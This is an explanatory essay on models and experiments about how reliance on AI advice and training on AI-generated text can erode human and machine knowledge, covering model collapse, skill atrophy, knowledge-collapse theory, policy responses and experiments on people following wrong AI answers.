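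An archive of old text preserves what was true when people wrote it but doesn't include what has changed since. Le therefore distinguishes two ways in which copying loses knowledge. In loss in transmission, the copy is a worse version of something that is still true, like a recipe with a missing line. In staleness, the only kind of loss in Rogers' model, the copy is perfect but the world has changed, as with an accurate copy of last year's timetable.

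A single equation covers both. Let *q* be the share of facts that one model holds correctly. Fresh human text supplies a given fact to the next model with probability φ. If it does not, the next model can still get the fact from the previous one, provided that the previous model had it, that copying preserves it (probability σ) and that it is still true (probability 1 − *u*). So

*q*(new) = φ + (1 − φ) σ (1 − *u*) *q*.

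If φ is zero, *q* shrinks in every generation unless copying is perfect and nothing ever changes.

#### Tests in a fixed world

Le trained series of small language models, each trained partly on text generated by the one before it. The simplest were trigram models, which mainly predict each word from the previous two. These series started from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* or Melville's *Moby-Dick*. After twelve generations without fresh text, the Darwin series kept only 20% of its rare words, and one output read "struggle of the on that may inheritable detected i hybrids, kept". The series kept 49% of its rare words with 10% fresh text, 75% with 30% fresh text, and all of them when each model trained on all past data.

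Chance alone accounts for these losses. A word that appears once or twice in one sample can easily be missing from the next, and then it can only come back through fresh text. A calculation based on word frequencies, with nothing fitted to the results, predicted the share of rare words to within three percentage points at every generation.

OPT-125m, a language model pretrained on a large body of text, kept 59% of the rare words after ten generations of training on its own output, while the calculation predicted 33%. Every generation started from the same pretrained model, which apparently restored some of what copying had lost.

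Filtering the output increased the loss of rare words when the filter favoured typical text. OPT-125m's successors kept 5% of the rare words when trained on the half of its output to which it assigned the highest probability, compared with 57% when trained on a random half. Such a filter only compares text with what the model already contains, so it adds no information about the world.

#### A world of 2,000 changing facts

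When Le's training text moved on to new material, the models lacked some of the new words, but what they had copied was mostly still correct, because new text does not necessarily make old text false. To test staleness, he needed facts that could become wrong, so he invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities. In every generation, each person moved to another city with a set probability. OPT-125m learned from sentences about where the people lived, some written from the current facts and the rest by the previous model.

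He compared two designs. In one, each generation restarted from the original pretrained model. In the other, each generation started from the previous generation's weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. The table gives the results with 30% fresh text, averaged over generations 6 to 10. "Outdated" means the model named a city where the person used to live.

| Chance that a person moves | Restart: correct | Restart: outdated | Inherit: correct | Inherit: outdated | All text fresh: correct |
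|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 0% | 65% | 0% | 55% |
| 0.05 | 20% | 2% | 55% | 5% | 53% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 3% | 50% | 8% | 53% |
| 0.2 | 15% | 5% | 40% | 14% | 52% |
| 0.4 | 12% | 8% | 28% | 21% | 53% |

The top row shows loss in transmission alone. Nobody has moved, so no answer can be outdated, yet a restarting model gets only 19% of the facts right, compared with 55% for one trained entirely on fresh text. In the lower rows, outdated facts add to the loss. Models that inherit weights do much better in a static world because they add new facts to those they already hold, but they also retain more outdated facts. On abstracts of research papers, inheriting models did worse on rare words than restarting ones.

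For restarting models, Le measured φ and σ in the static world and then used the equation to predict accuracy when people moved. For people mentioned a moderate number of times, the predictions were off by about two percentage points on average. The equation did poorly for models that inherited weights, and he could not calibrate it for the people mentioned most often. The tests support the distinction between the two kinds of loss, but they cannot show how much knowledge a large commercial system would lose, because the models were tiny by current standards and the facts were of the simplest kind.

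### Who supplies the fresh text

These experiments had as much fresh text as their design required. In reality, people have to find things out and write them down, and they may stop if they can ask an AI instead. Le's mathematical model includes this choice. He derived its results and checked them by simulating the same model, but did not test them with trained language models or real users.

Suppose that each fact changes with probability *u* between one AI model and the next. As in Rogers' model, people who find a fact out for themselves are right and earn 1 − *c*. People who ask the AI spend nothing and are right with probability *a*, the AI's accuracy. Everyone writes down what they believe, and the next AI trains on that text together with some that the current AI writes directly. Let *f* be the share of the whole corpus that comes from people who found things out. If copying is perfect,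 the next AI's accuracy is

*a*(new) = (1 − *u*)(*f* + (1 − *f*)*a*).

An answer is correct only if it came either from someone who found out the fact or from a correct earlier answer, and the fact has not changed by the time somebody asks.

As with copying, the population settles where people do equally well by asking the AI or finding out for themselves. The AI's accuracy is then *a* = 1 − *c*, where *c* is the effort of finding out as a fraction of the value of being right. Accuracy therefore depends on how hard it is for people to find out without the AI, however well the AI is designed. If finding out takes 30% of the value of being right, the AI will be right 70% of the time.

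The equation also gives the amount of fresh text needed to maintain that accuracy. When accuracy is steady, *a*(new) equals *a*, and rearranging gives

*a*(*u* + (1 − *u*)*f*) = (1 − *u*)*f*.

Putting 1 − *c* in place of *a* and solving for *f* gives

*f* = *u*(1 − *c*) / (*c*(1 − *u*)).

With *u* = 0.05 and *c* = 0.3, this is 0.035/0.285, so about 12% of the corpus must be fresh. If the AI writes none of the corpus directly, about 12% of people must keep learning for themselves, the same share as in Rogers' model without any AI. If the AI writes 30% of the corpus, people write only 70%, and the share who must keep learning rises to 0.123/0.7, or about 18%. If the AI writes 60%, the share is 31%. If it writes more than about 88%, it would not be accurate enough to be worth asking even if everyone were a learner.

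When 18% of people learn and the rest are right 70% of the time, about 75% of people are right, compared with 100% when everybody learned. The average payoff is 0.70 in both cases. When Le simulated the arrival of an AI, the payoff rose at first, while most people were still learning and the AI was accurate, then fell back to 0.70 as more people relied on the AI. An evaluation soon after the AI's arrival would have recorded a gain that later disappeared.

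More realistic assumptions increase the amount of fresh text needed. If copying preserves only 90% of facts, the formula gives a required share of 29% instead of 12%, and 19% even if the world never changed. Accuracy also suffers if the AI gives whatever answer most of its corpus supports, because it repeats an outdated fact until most of the corpus has the new version. In a simulation with nine statements about each fact, this raised the required share from 12% to 32%. In all these cases accuracy still settled at 0.70.

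#### When finding out is harder for some people

The paradox weakens when people differ in how hard they find learning. Suppose that *c* is spread evenly between 0 and 0.6, which keeps the average at 0.3, and that the AI writes 30% of the corpus. Its accuracy then settles at 0.81. People whose *c* is below 0.19, about 32% of the population, do better by learning for themselves and earn about 0.90 on average. The other 68% ask the AI and earn 0.81. The overall average is 0.84, compared with 0.70 if everybody learned.

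Someone with *c* = 0.6 gains the most, earning 0.81 instead of 0.40, while those who still learn gain nothing.

This comparison somewhat overstates the AI's benefit, because people could copy one another before it existed. In this model, using an AI that writes no text directly is equivalent to copying a random person without effort. Its accuracy would settle at 0.84, and average payoff would be about 0.86 by the same calculation. Average payoff with an AI that writes 30% of the corpus is therefore higher than if nobody copied, but slightly lower than if people copied each other without effort. Asking a person usually takes some effort, so the AI's effect on a real population would lie somewhere between the two comparisons.

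#### When checking is worth the effort

Now let people who ask also check the answer, at an effort *k*, and find out for themselves if it is wrong. They pay *k* every time and *c* only when the AI fails, so they earn 1 − *k* − (1 − *a*)*c*. At the equilibrium without checking, *a* = 1 − *c* and the AI fails with probability *c*, which makes a checker's payoff 1 − *k* − *c*². Everyone else earns 1 − *c*. Checking therefore pays if

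*k* < *c* − *c*² = *c*(1 − *c*).

For *c* = 0.3 the limit is 0.21, the same point at which checking died out among people who copied each other. The limit is highest, at 0.25, when *c* = 0.5. It falls for harder questions, to 0.09 at *c* = 0.9, because someone who catches a wrong answer must then do work that is hardly worth doing. But people may most want a second opinion on those harder questions.

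If checking is easy enough, and enough of it can keep the AI accurate, the population settles at a mix of people who check and people who simply ask. Le shows that this mix is stable. With *k* = 0.05, the AI's accuracy and the average payoff both settle at about 0.93 instead of 0.70.

With *u* = 0.05, the formulas imply that an accuracy of 0.93 requires 68% of the corpus to come from people who checked or found out for themselves. If the AI writes none of the corpus, 68% of people must check, and if it writes 30%, about 98% must. If it writes more than about 32%, accuracy falls below 0.93 even if everybody checks. The people who check are still right, but they have more errors to correct.

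Le recommends tools that link an answer to its source because they could lower *k*. But the derivation assumes that checks never miss an error, so a link to a page that repeats the AI's mistake would not count as a check.

### When asking makes people worse at finding out

In Le's model, *c* stays the same however long people have relied on the AI. If lack of practice made finding out harder for everyone and raised *c* from 0.3 to 0.5, people would accept a less accurate AI because their alternative had also become worse. The AI's accuracy would settle at 50% instead of 70%, average payoff would fall to 0.50, and only 5% of the corpus would need to be fresh.

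Collins and colleagues simulated a loss of this kind. Each time a person learned from the AI, that person's chance of success when learning alone fell by a tenth. After seven uses, a chance of 0.627 falls to 0.30. Even when people checked the AI's answers and relearned if necessary, fewer ended up with the right answer than in simulations where using the AI did no damage, because checking does little for someone who can no longer find the right answer.

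Two changes prevented or reversed the loss. When people could also learn from other people, which took more effort but did not weaken their skills, the population came to prefer this and stayed well informed. In another simulation, the population began in the poor state and recovered after the AI was phased out. People in the model cannot regain lost skill, so the recovery presumably came from newcomers who had never used the AI. The penalty of one tenth was assumed rather than measured.

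In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026) found that a population can get stuck even when skill recovers with practice. In their model, someone who works unaided earns an amount equal to their skill, which rises towards 1 with practice and falls towards 0 while they use AI. Someone who uses AI earns a fixed benefit minus a penalty that grows with the number of users, because users' work becomes more alike and so less valuable. People tend to switch to whichever option they see working well for others.

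With a benefit of 0.9 and a penalty of up to 0.25, the model has two stable states. In one, nearly everyone works unaided and earns almost 1. In the other, nearly everyone uses AI and earns about 0.65. The second state lasts because the few who go back to unaided work are out of practice and earn even less at first. In Rogers' model, returning to learning is always worth 1 − *c*, but here it is worth less the more people have relied on AI.

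The population's state depends on its history. In one set of simulations, people kept working unaided until the benefit of AI reached about 0.96. Once they had switched to AI, they didn't go back until the benefit fell to about 0.79. These thresholds are further apart, at 0.92 and 0.33, if people's habits change much faster than their skills. If people keep the same habits for a long time, the population is less likely to get stuck in one state but may split into highly skilled people who work unaided and dependent people who use AI. A population split this way can have the same average skill, 0.60, as one in which people have middling skill, so a survey that reports only the average would not show the difference.

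People may not need to give up AI to avoid getting stuck. In the model, the stuck state disappears if AI users keep enough of their skill, for instance because the tool makes them do part of the work. Making AI output more varied is less helpful because it reduces the penalty for doing what everyone else does, so widespread use can persist even when AI's benefit is lower. Frigerio and colleagues tested their equations against simulations of the same process, not against data on people.

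Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, assume that people need some skill to gain more, which makes lost skill much harder to recover. Under their equation, someone who starts from nothing relearns about 25 times more slowly than someone with middling skill. People hand over more work as AI becomes more capable than they are, and at a certain point their skill collapses. In the simulations, average skill stays above 0.80 while AI's capability is below 0.80, on a scale where 1 is expert level, but falls to 0.16 when AI reaches 0.90. They also find that requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI preserves most of their skill.

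The evidence for this threshold is weak. Park and colleagues fitted the equations to mathematics scores from PISA, the international tests of 15-year-olds, in 15 countries. They used internet adoption as a stand-in for how much thinking people hand over to machines, but many other things changed in schools as internet use spread. The average OECD score fell only from 500 to 472 between 2003 and 2022, so the data contain no collapse that could confirm the threshold or show where it lies.

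## Models in which people end up worse off than before AI

A population can settle below its starting point only if something keeps copiers from going back to learning or makes learning less beneficial than it used to be. Local copying kept copiers from going back in the grid simulations, and lost skill made learning less beneficial in the models of people who fall out of practice. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) adds another model of this kind, in which people's capacity to adapt collapses once AI use passes a threshold. In the same model, this capacity grows faster if AI leads people to explore more instead of exploring for them.

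In two other models from 2026, someone who keeps working without AI becomes worse off because other people have switched to it, even if no one loses skill.

### General knowledge as a by-product

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) assumes that a good decision requires two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge is useful to everyone, such as how shares and bonds work or how a disease progresses. Context-specific knowledge concerns one person's situation, such as how much risk an investor can bear or which symptoms a patient has. In the model, general knowledge may have some value alone, but context-specific knowledge is worthless without it. For example, a list of symptoms does not help a doctor who does not know what causes them.

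People acquire general and context-specific knowledge through the same effort. A programmer who traces a rare bug gets a working system and also learns something that would help other programmers if she wrote it up. The general knowledge people add is a pure learning externality. One person's contribution doesn't noticeably change what the whole community knows, so people consider only the context-specific knowledge when deciding how much effort to make.

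In this model, AI advice provides only context-specific knowledge. The more accurate the advice is, the less people gain by working things out themselves, so they make less effort and contribute less general knowledge. With less general knowledge, people also gain less from knowing their own situation, so they make even less effort.

#### How general knowledge wears away

General knowledge in the model is a shared estimate of something that keeps changing. Its precision, *X*, is one divided by the variance of the estimate's error, so a higher *X* means that the estimate tends to be closer to the truth. New learning adds to the precision in each period, and change in the world (the drift) takes some of it away:

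1/*X*(new) = 1/(*X* + new learning) + drift.

With a drift of 0.1, *X* can never exceed 10, because even a perfect estimate is slightly out of date one period later. Suppose that people's efforts add 5 to *X* in each period. If *X* starts at 5, learning raises it to 10 and drift returns it to 5 (1/10 + 0.1 = 0.2, and 1/0.2 = 5). If AI advice halves the learning to 2.5, *X* drops to 4.3 after one period and 4.0 after two, and settles at 3.9.

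This loss is small, since the chance that an estimate is right, which in the model means within one unit of the truth, falls only from 97% to 95%. However, the calculation holds new learning fixed at 2.5, whereas in the full model the fall in *X* discourages effort further.

#### Why welfare peaks at a middling accuracy

An invented case shows how the parts work together. Drift is again 0.1, and learning adds 5 per period before AI arrives. A decision is worth 1 if the person is right about both kinds of knowledge, and nothing otherwise. Without effort or AI, people guess their own context correctly 68% of the time. A 1% fall in the reward for effort reduces effort by 1%. The model's equations then give these long-run results:

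| Right about context with AI and no effort | New learning | *X* | Right about general knowledge | Right about context | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5.0 | 5.0 | 97% | 73% | 0.69 |
| 82% | 2.7 | 4.0 | 95% | 84% | 0.79 |
| 92% | 1.1 | 2.8 | 91% | 92% | 0.84 |
| 96% | 0.5 | 2.0 | 84% | 96% | 0.81 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 1.0 | 68% | 99% | 0.67 |

The payoff is the chance of being right about both general knowledge and context, minus a small amount for effort. Until the AI's accuracy reaches about 92%, people gain more on context than they lose on general knowledge. Beyond that, they have little left to gain on context, while each further loss of general knowledge does more damage than the last. At 99%, people are slightly worse off than they were without AI.

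Someone who gives up the AI at that point does even worse. Her payoff is about 0.48, down from 0.69 before AI, because the general knowledge that made her own efforts worthwhile is gone. Unlike in Rogers' model, a learner's payoff falls when others put in less effort, so it no longer sets a lower limit on the average payoff.

The loss also takes a long time to appear. If an AI with 99% accuracy arrives while *X* is still 5, the average payoff jumps to about 0.96 and takes more than a dozen periods to drop below 0.69. Everyone relies on the same estimate, so as it gets worse, people tend to be wrong about general matters at the same time and in the same direction.

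Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the long-run payoff has a single peak as AI advice becomes more accurate, provided people can correctly guess their own context at least about 48% of the time without effort or AI. The payoff may be highest with no AI at all. It falls towards zero as the advice approaches perfect accuracy.

#### When knowledge disappears altogether

If effort responds strongly enough to its reward, general knowledge can fall and not recover. This can happen when the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%, is above 4.

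That number comes from what happens when general knowledge is already scarce. Rearranging the law of motion gives the new learning that keeps *X* where it is:

new learning needed = drift × *X*² / (1 − drift × *X*).

When *X* is small, halving it cuts the learning needed to maintain it to about a quarter. It also cuts the reward for effort to about 71%, because the chance of being right about general knowledge is then proportional to the square root of *X*. With an elasticity of 4, effort falls to 0.71⁴, or about a quarter, which is just enough to maintain *X*. With an elasticity of 2, effort falls only to half and knowledge recovers, while with an elasticity of 6 it falls to an eighth and knowledge keeps shrinking.

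When the elasticity is above 4 and the AI's accuracy is below a certain threshold, general knowledge survives if it starts above a critical level, which rises as the AI's advice gets better. Once accuracy passes the threshold, general knowledge disappears whatever its starting level. The change is sudden, because a community just below the threshold can still have a substantial stock of knowledge. Close to the threshold, people also know less about their own situations as the AI improves, because the learning they give up is worth more than the extra accuracy.

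#### Why pooling helps

Acemoglu and colleagues divide the population into communities that share what their members learn. In a larger community, the same individual effort adds more to what everyone can use, which makes effort more worthwhile, so members put in more. As a result, general knowledge and average payoff always rise with community size, and the community can withstand more accurate advice. But this resilience grows more slowly as the community gets larger. In very large communities, each tenfold increase in size adds the same amount to the precision of advice the community can withstand.

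An AI that passes on what people have found out can distort it. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, study an AI that learns from people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. If the AI updates too quickly, no choice of training weights reliably improves learning across a broad range of settings. AI systems trained on local or topic-specific data do improve learning, and replacing them with a single global system makes it worse on at least one subject.

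### When people share the results of their work

*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion without dividing knowledge into kinds. In its collaboration game, people work in pairs, as colleagues do on a report. Each person can work unaided, hand their part to an AI or do nothing. A person's work is worth *b*, split equally between the two, but only the person who does it makes the effort. Using AI takes less effort than working unaided. People imitate those who are doing better.

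Baumann and colleagues assume that the AI's work is as good as a person's when nobody else uses it, and that it gets worse as use spreads because later models train on more AI-made material. They call this decline model collapse.

Without AI, people work on a task only if their half of the benefit exceeds the effort. Baumann and colleagues call tasks that meet this condition high-incentive. On low-incentive tasks nobody works, even when both partners would gain if both did. Either kind of task can have weak or strong model collapse, which gives four types. In the example below, working unaided takes an effort of 2 and using AI takes 1.5. A person's work is worth 4.5 on high-incentive tasks and 3.5 on low-incentive ones. If everybody used AI, the value of the AI's work would fall by 0.4 under weak collapse and by 2 under strong collapse.

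| Incentive and collapse | Possible case | Without AI | With AI | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, weak | Transcribing recordings | Nobody works | Everyone uses AI | 0 → 1.60 |
| Low, strong | Documenting code | Nobody works | 25% use AI, the rest do nothing | 0 → 0.38 |
| High, weak | Medical diagnosis with AI support | Everyone works unaided | Everyone uses AI | 2.50 → 2.60 |
| High, strong | Poetry, journalism, research | Everyone works unaided | 50% use AI, the rest work unaided | 2.50 → 2.25 |

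AI always helps with low-incentive tasks, because some work gets done that nobody did before. On high-incentive tasks with weak collapse, it helps only if the effort saved (0.5 here) is greater than the loss of quality. If the loss of quality were 0.8, everybody would still use AI, and the average payoff would fall to 2.20.

The main theorem covers the last row. Whenever a high-incentive task settles into a stable mix of AI users and people who work unaided, the average payoff is lower than before AI. Using AI saves each user 0.5 in effort. The user bears only half of any loss in quality, so AI use keeps spreading until the AI's work is worth 1.0 less than a person's. Each use of AI then produces a net loss of 0.5, and with half the population using AI, the average payoff falls by 0.25.

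If people worked alone and bore the whole loss of quality, AI use would stop spreading when that loss equalled the effort saved. The average payoff would then be the same as without AI, as in Rogers' paradox. Sharing the results with a partner pushes the average payoff below that level.

The proof works for any pattern of decline, not only a straight line. It applies even if the AI starts out better than people, provided its quality later falls far enough that some people work unaided.

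#### Does the theorem count against all AI use?

Baumann and colleagues conclude that society would be better off without generative AI for any job in which some human activity is worth keeping. This follows if the only choices are no AI and unrestricted use. But their formulas show that a little AI use is better than none. In the example, average payoff is highest, at 2.53, when one person in eight uses AI. Imitation then raises use to half of people.

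Once collapse is strong, faster deterioration also does less harm, because it deters people sooner. If universal use would reduce the value of AI work by 4 instead of 2, only a quarter of people would use it, and the average payoff would fall half as much.

They also treat a lasting mix of human and AI work as a sign of the harmful feedback. That inference is weaker outside the model, where people differ. People who find a task much harder than others do may use AI while the others work unaided, even if the AI's quality never changes. The mix could then leave people better off, as it did in Le's model when the burden of learning varied.

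#### How habits spread the loss

People who get used to AI on one task may use it on others where it does harm. Baumann and colleagues model people who divide their time between a routine task, where AI helps, and a creative one, where it lowers their payoff. If their habits are strong, they must handle both tasks the same way. In the paper's example, AI lowers average payoff by 0.12 when people spend all their time on the creative task. The loss grows to 0.75 when they spend 56% of their time on the routine task, even though AI helps with that task.

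More than half of the difference that habits make at that point comes from the world without AI, where the same rigid habit makes people do the routine task by hand. They would otherwise skip it, and doing it benefits their partners. AI removes this accidental benefit. If people could choose separately for each task, AI would raise average payoff by 0.40 at the same division of time. Baumann and colleagues also simulated weaker habits by attaching a small penalty to switching. Some harmful spillover appeared even with a penalty of 0.02, but only when people spent nearly all their time on the creative task.

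### How well the assumptions hold up

#### How strongly effort responds

An elasticity above 4 is a demanding condition, because it means that a 10% cut in the reward for effort reduces effort by more than a third. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that Acemoglu and colleagues do not measure this elasticity, and that it probably differs between occupations. Licensing rules and liability require doctors and lawyers to keep learning, and many also care about their reputation or enjoy the work. AI could reduce effort much more where people make an effort only to get an answer and nobody checks how they got it.

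Kallel and El Louadi suggest comparing teams or firms that receive capable AI systems at different times. Researchers would record how much people contribute to shared repositories and documentation, and would distinguish those who contribute less from those who stop altogether. The resulting elasticity would need converting before it could be compared with the 4 in the condition for the trap. It describes how effort responds to the accuracy of AI, while the condition concerns how effort responds to the reward for that effort. Kallel and El Louadi also warn that visible contributions could fall because the same reasoning has moved to private chats or internal wikis.

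The threshold depends on how strongly contributions to general knowledge respond to effort. In an extension by Acemoglu and colleagues, the threshold drops from 4 to 2 if a 1% fall in effort reduces those contributions by 2%, and rises to 8 if it reduces them by only 0.5%.

A low elasticity would rule out the trap but not a loss. The elasticity in the invented case above was only 1, and very accurate advice still left people worse off. Kallel and El Louadi's rough version of the model is more reassuring: if effort responds weakly, the best accuracy is at or near the highest that technology allows, though the original model doesn't guarantee this.

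People might also use the time AI saves them to work on harder problems and publish what they find. Neither Acemoglu and colleagues nor Baumann and colleagues include this possibility in their models. If many people used their time this way, general knowledge could grow as they handed routine questions to AI.

#### How much one kind of knowledge needs the other

Total collapse also depends on the assumption that context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge. If context-specific knowledge had any value alone, people would still make some effort to learn after general knowledge had disappeared, and that effort would start to rebuild general knowledge. General knowledge could settle at a very low level, but not at zero.

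The assumption fits a doctor who has to interpret an AI's report about a patient, but it fits less well when the AI does the whole job. Acemoglu and colleagues mention systems that might trade on an investor's behalf. Such an investor could benefit without understanding bonds, as long as the system had that knowledge. The model doesn't cover this case because, in its basic version, the AI provides information only about the user's situation and people supply the general knowledge.

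Kallel and El Louadi object to the model's two fixed categories because new technologies create new kinds of competence, such as judging a machine's output, and the model can record only the loss of old ones. They add that people raised similar alarms about writing and printing, but accept that AI differs because it replaces reasoning as well as memory. Their objection shows that the model could overstate the loss, but they do not estimate how much the new competences are worth.

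#### General knowledge from AI and from specialists

Kallel and El Louadi think the model's weakest point is its assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. They cite AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system whose protein structure predictions are available to scientists everywhere. AI systems also produce new mathematics, which a computer can check. Acemoglu and colleagues cover this case in an extension, which Kallel and El Louadi overlook. In the extension, AI adds a fixed amount of "synthetic data", or knowledge generated without human effort, to what is newly learned in each period. General knowledge then never falls to zero. It still declines as advice gets more accurate, but only because the model holds AI's contribution constant. If systems that give better advice also discover more, general knowledge could rise.

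People can provide the same steady supply of general knowledge. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that everyone in the model is identical and that nobody produces general knowledge as their main work. Her title refers to anthropological research on women past childbearing age, who helped younger relatives survive. She argues that these women's experience also preserves knowledge. Senior practitioners in medicine or law could play this role, since they have reasons to maintain shared knowledge even when they don't need the answers themselves.

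Even a small supply of new learning from specialists or AI systems makes a large difference, because precision at low levels rises with the square root of new learning. Suppose they add 1 unit per period in the invented case, a fifth of what everyone's learning added before AI. If everybody else stopped learning, *X* would settle at 2.7, and people would be right about general knowledge 90% of the time. With nearly perfect advice, the average payoff would be about 0.90, well above the 0.69 before AI. A supply of about 0.12, little more than 2% of the original learning, would be enough to keep people from ending up worse off than before AI.

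The catastrophic result occurs only in a field where almost all general knowledge is a by-product of people solving their own problems, and where AI can't replace that knowledge. Repairing unusual machines may fit this description better than molecular biology does. Specialists are not entirely safe from this mechanism, because they begin as novices. Acemoglu and colleagues cite work by the economist Enrique Ide in which automating entry-level jobs disrupts the passing on of experience.

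#### Whether AI gets worse with use

Baumann and colleagues' theorem holds only if the quality of AI work falls as more people use AI. They cite experiments on model collapse, the most alarming of which discard old data, but they don't estimate the size of the decline for any real task. New models have become more capable since late 2022 while use has spread widely, so there is no sign of a decline yet. This doesn't refute the assumption, because better training methods could be hiding a decline caused by heavier use. Outdated facts may be a more plausible cause of decline than training on AI text, at least in fields that change quickly.

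Acemoglu and colleagues do not need this assumption, because the accuracy of AI advice is fixed in their model. Kallel and El Louadi nevertheless describe an eventual decline in the quality of advice as the theory's most distinctive prediction. If advice stayed accurate, that would count against Kallel and El Louadi's extended version but not against the original model, in which people end up worse off even though the advice does not get worse.

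### Making advice less precise on purpose

If very accurate AI advice discourages learning, a regulator could in principle raise long-run welfare by making the advice less accurate. In Acemoglu and colleagues' analysis, the regulator first blocks AI advice until general knowledge has recovered beyond the critical level. It then allows the advice back with enough random noise to keep accuracy at the level that maximizes long-run payoff. A community that still has enough general knowledge can skip the ban, although MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes both phases as necessary.

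In the invented example, lowering the AI's accuracy from 99% to 92% raises long-run payoff from 0.67 to 0.84. But if this limit on accuracy were imposed just after the AI arrived, when general knowledge was still intact, average payoff would immediately drop from 0.96 to 0.90. Each user would also prefer the more accurate advice at every later point, because one person's effort has no noticeable effect on general knowledge.

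Acemoglu and colleagues judge a policy by its average payoff over an unlimited future, so a temporary loss doesn't affect the result, however long it lasts. If a patient receives worse medical advice during the ban, for example, that harm isn't counted. The analysis therefore identifies the best long-run outcome, but it can't show whether reaching it is worth the harm to people alive at the time.

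Finding the right precision would also be difficult. In very large communities where a trap exists, the best precision is at least 80% of the level at which collapse becomes certain. A regulator who set the limit 25% too high could therefore cause the collapse the policy was meant to prevent.

The limit could also be unnecessary. If specialists or AI systems add the 1 unit per period described earlier, lowering accuracy from 99% to 92% reduces long-run payoff from 0.90 to 0.87. Whether the limit helps or harms depends on how much they add per period, which nobody has measured.

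Developers have little reason to cooperate, because users would leave for a competitor with better advice. Kallel and El Louadi think a general limit would need an international agreement that countries could hardly verify. They think individual professions might manage their own limits, though, since some already restrict how their members give advice. Robbins rejects the idea of a limit altogether and compares it to spoiling the food supply so that children have to forage.

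Other measures could protect learning without making every answer worse. People could be required to do a share of their tasks unaided, as in Park and colleagues' simulations, which leaves the advice on their other tasks intact. A tax could instead discourage AI use. *Generative AI and Data Quality* (2026) models the damage that AI-made material does to future training data. It finds that a tax on AI is best when many companies compete, but that a subsidy is better when a few dominate, because they already hold back too much to protect their data. Baumann and colleagues prefer labeling AI-made content so that developers can track it in training data.

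Better pooling of knowledge has the strongest support, because in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues it helps at every level of AI accuracy and elasticity of effort. In *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, Fetzer accepts the danger they describe and argues that markets make it worse by paying far more for private predictions than for checking and sharing knowledge. He wants universities and public agencies to take on that work. Unlike a limit on AI accuracy, better pooling doesn't require anyone to know where the threshold for collapse lies, and one country or profession can begin without waiting for the others.

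## Randomized experiments on people who are given AI advice

Real people behave neither like the copiers in Rogers' model, who adopt whatever answer they come across, nor like the critical learners in most later models, who catch every mistake. In some experiments, most participants follow AI advice that happens to be wrong. In others, professionals give good advice too little weight, or a chatbot that argues against its users' opinions for two months hardly changes them.

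### Too much reliance and too little

Researchers had found both patterns long before chatbots. Much of the early evidence on automation bias came from simulated flying, as in Skitka's experiment with students. Expertise does not reliably prevent the bias. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers were significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the tool.

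There is even older evidence of the opposite pattern, in which people trust algorithms too little. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies comparing clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas usually did at least as well, but many professionals kept trusting their own judgment. The term "algorithm aversion" dates from 2015, when Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even if the algorithm had been more accurate.

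People discount advice from other people too. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) cites a review which found that people typically move only about a third of the way towards an advisor's estimate, even when averaging it with their own would be more accurate.

These findings are compatible, because the same person can follow a tool where it is wrong and overrule it where it is right. How much the tool helps depends on how well people can tell these cases apart.

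### Questions that the AI gets wrong

Following good advice is sensible, so an experiment in which people follow it reveals little about their judgment. Marcoccia and colleagues therefore looked for questions that an AI would get wrong, and chose six about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated film. People rarely write about such details online, and the language model in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always invented an answer. Participants could write "I don't know" or leave any question blank. In all, 3,132 people took part in five experiments.

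In the first experiment, participants answered "I don't know" or something equivalent 36% of the time when they had no AI and 6% of the time when they could ask one. The AI failed to reply to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers. In the repeat, the share was 44% without AI and 3% with it.

The other three experiments added a financial incentive for half the participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". The table shows the last two experiments. In one, participants saw the AI's answer only if they asked for it, and in the other they saw it automatically.

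| Condition | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Advice on request** | | | |
| No AI, no money | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| No AI, money | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI, no money | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| AI, money | 8% | 16% | 76% |
| **Advice shown automatically** | | | |
| No AI, no money | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| No AI, money | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| AI, no money | 1% | 7% | 92% |
| AI, money | 7% | 14% | 79% |

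Under the payment rule, someone with average results in the on-request experiment would lose about 3 cents over the six questions without the AI and 36 cents with it. Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would lose nothing.

The AI filled gaps in people's knowledge, but it also led them to give up right answers that they knew or could have worked out. Across the conditions with no money at stake, participants were right 27% of the time on their own and 9% of the time with the AI, a fall of about two thirds. In the one experiment that asked about confidence, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 with the AI when no money was at stake. Only a little of that rise came from fewer people writing "I don't know." Even if everyone who wrote that had rated their confidence at zero, the remaining answers without AI would have averaged about 36.

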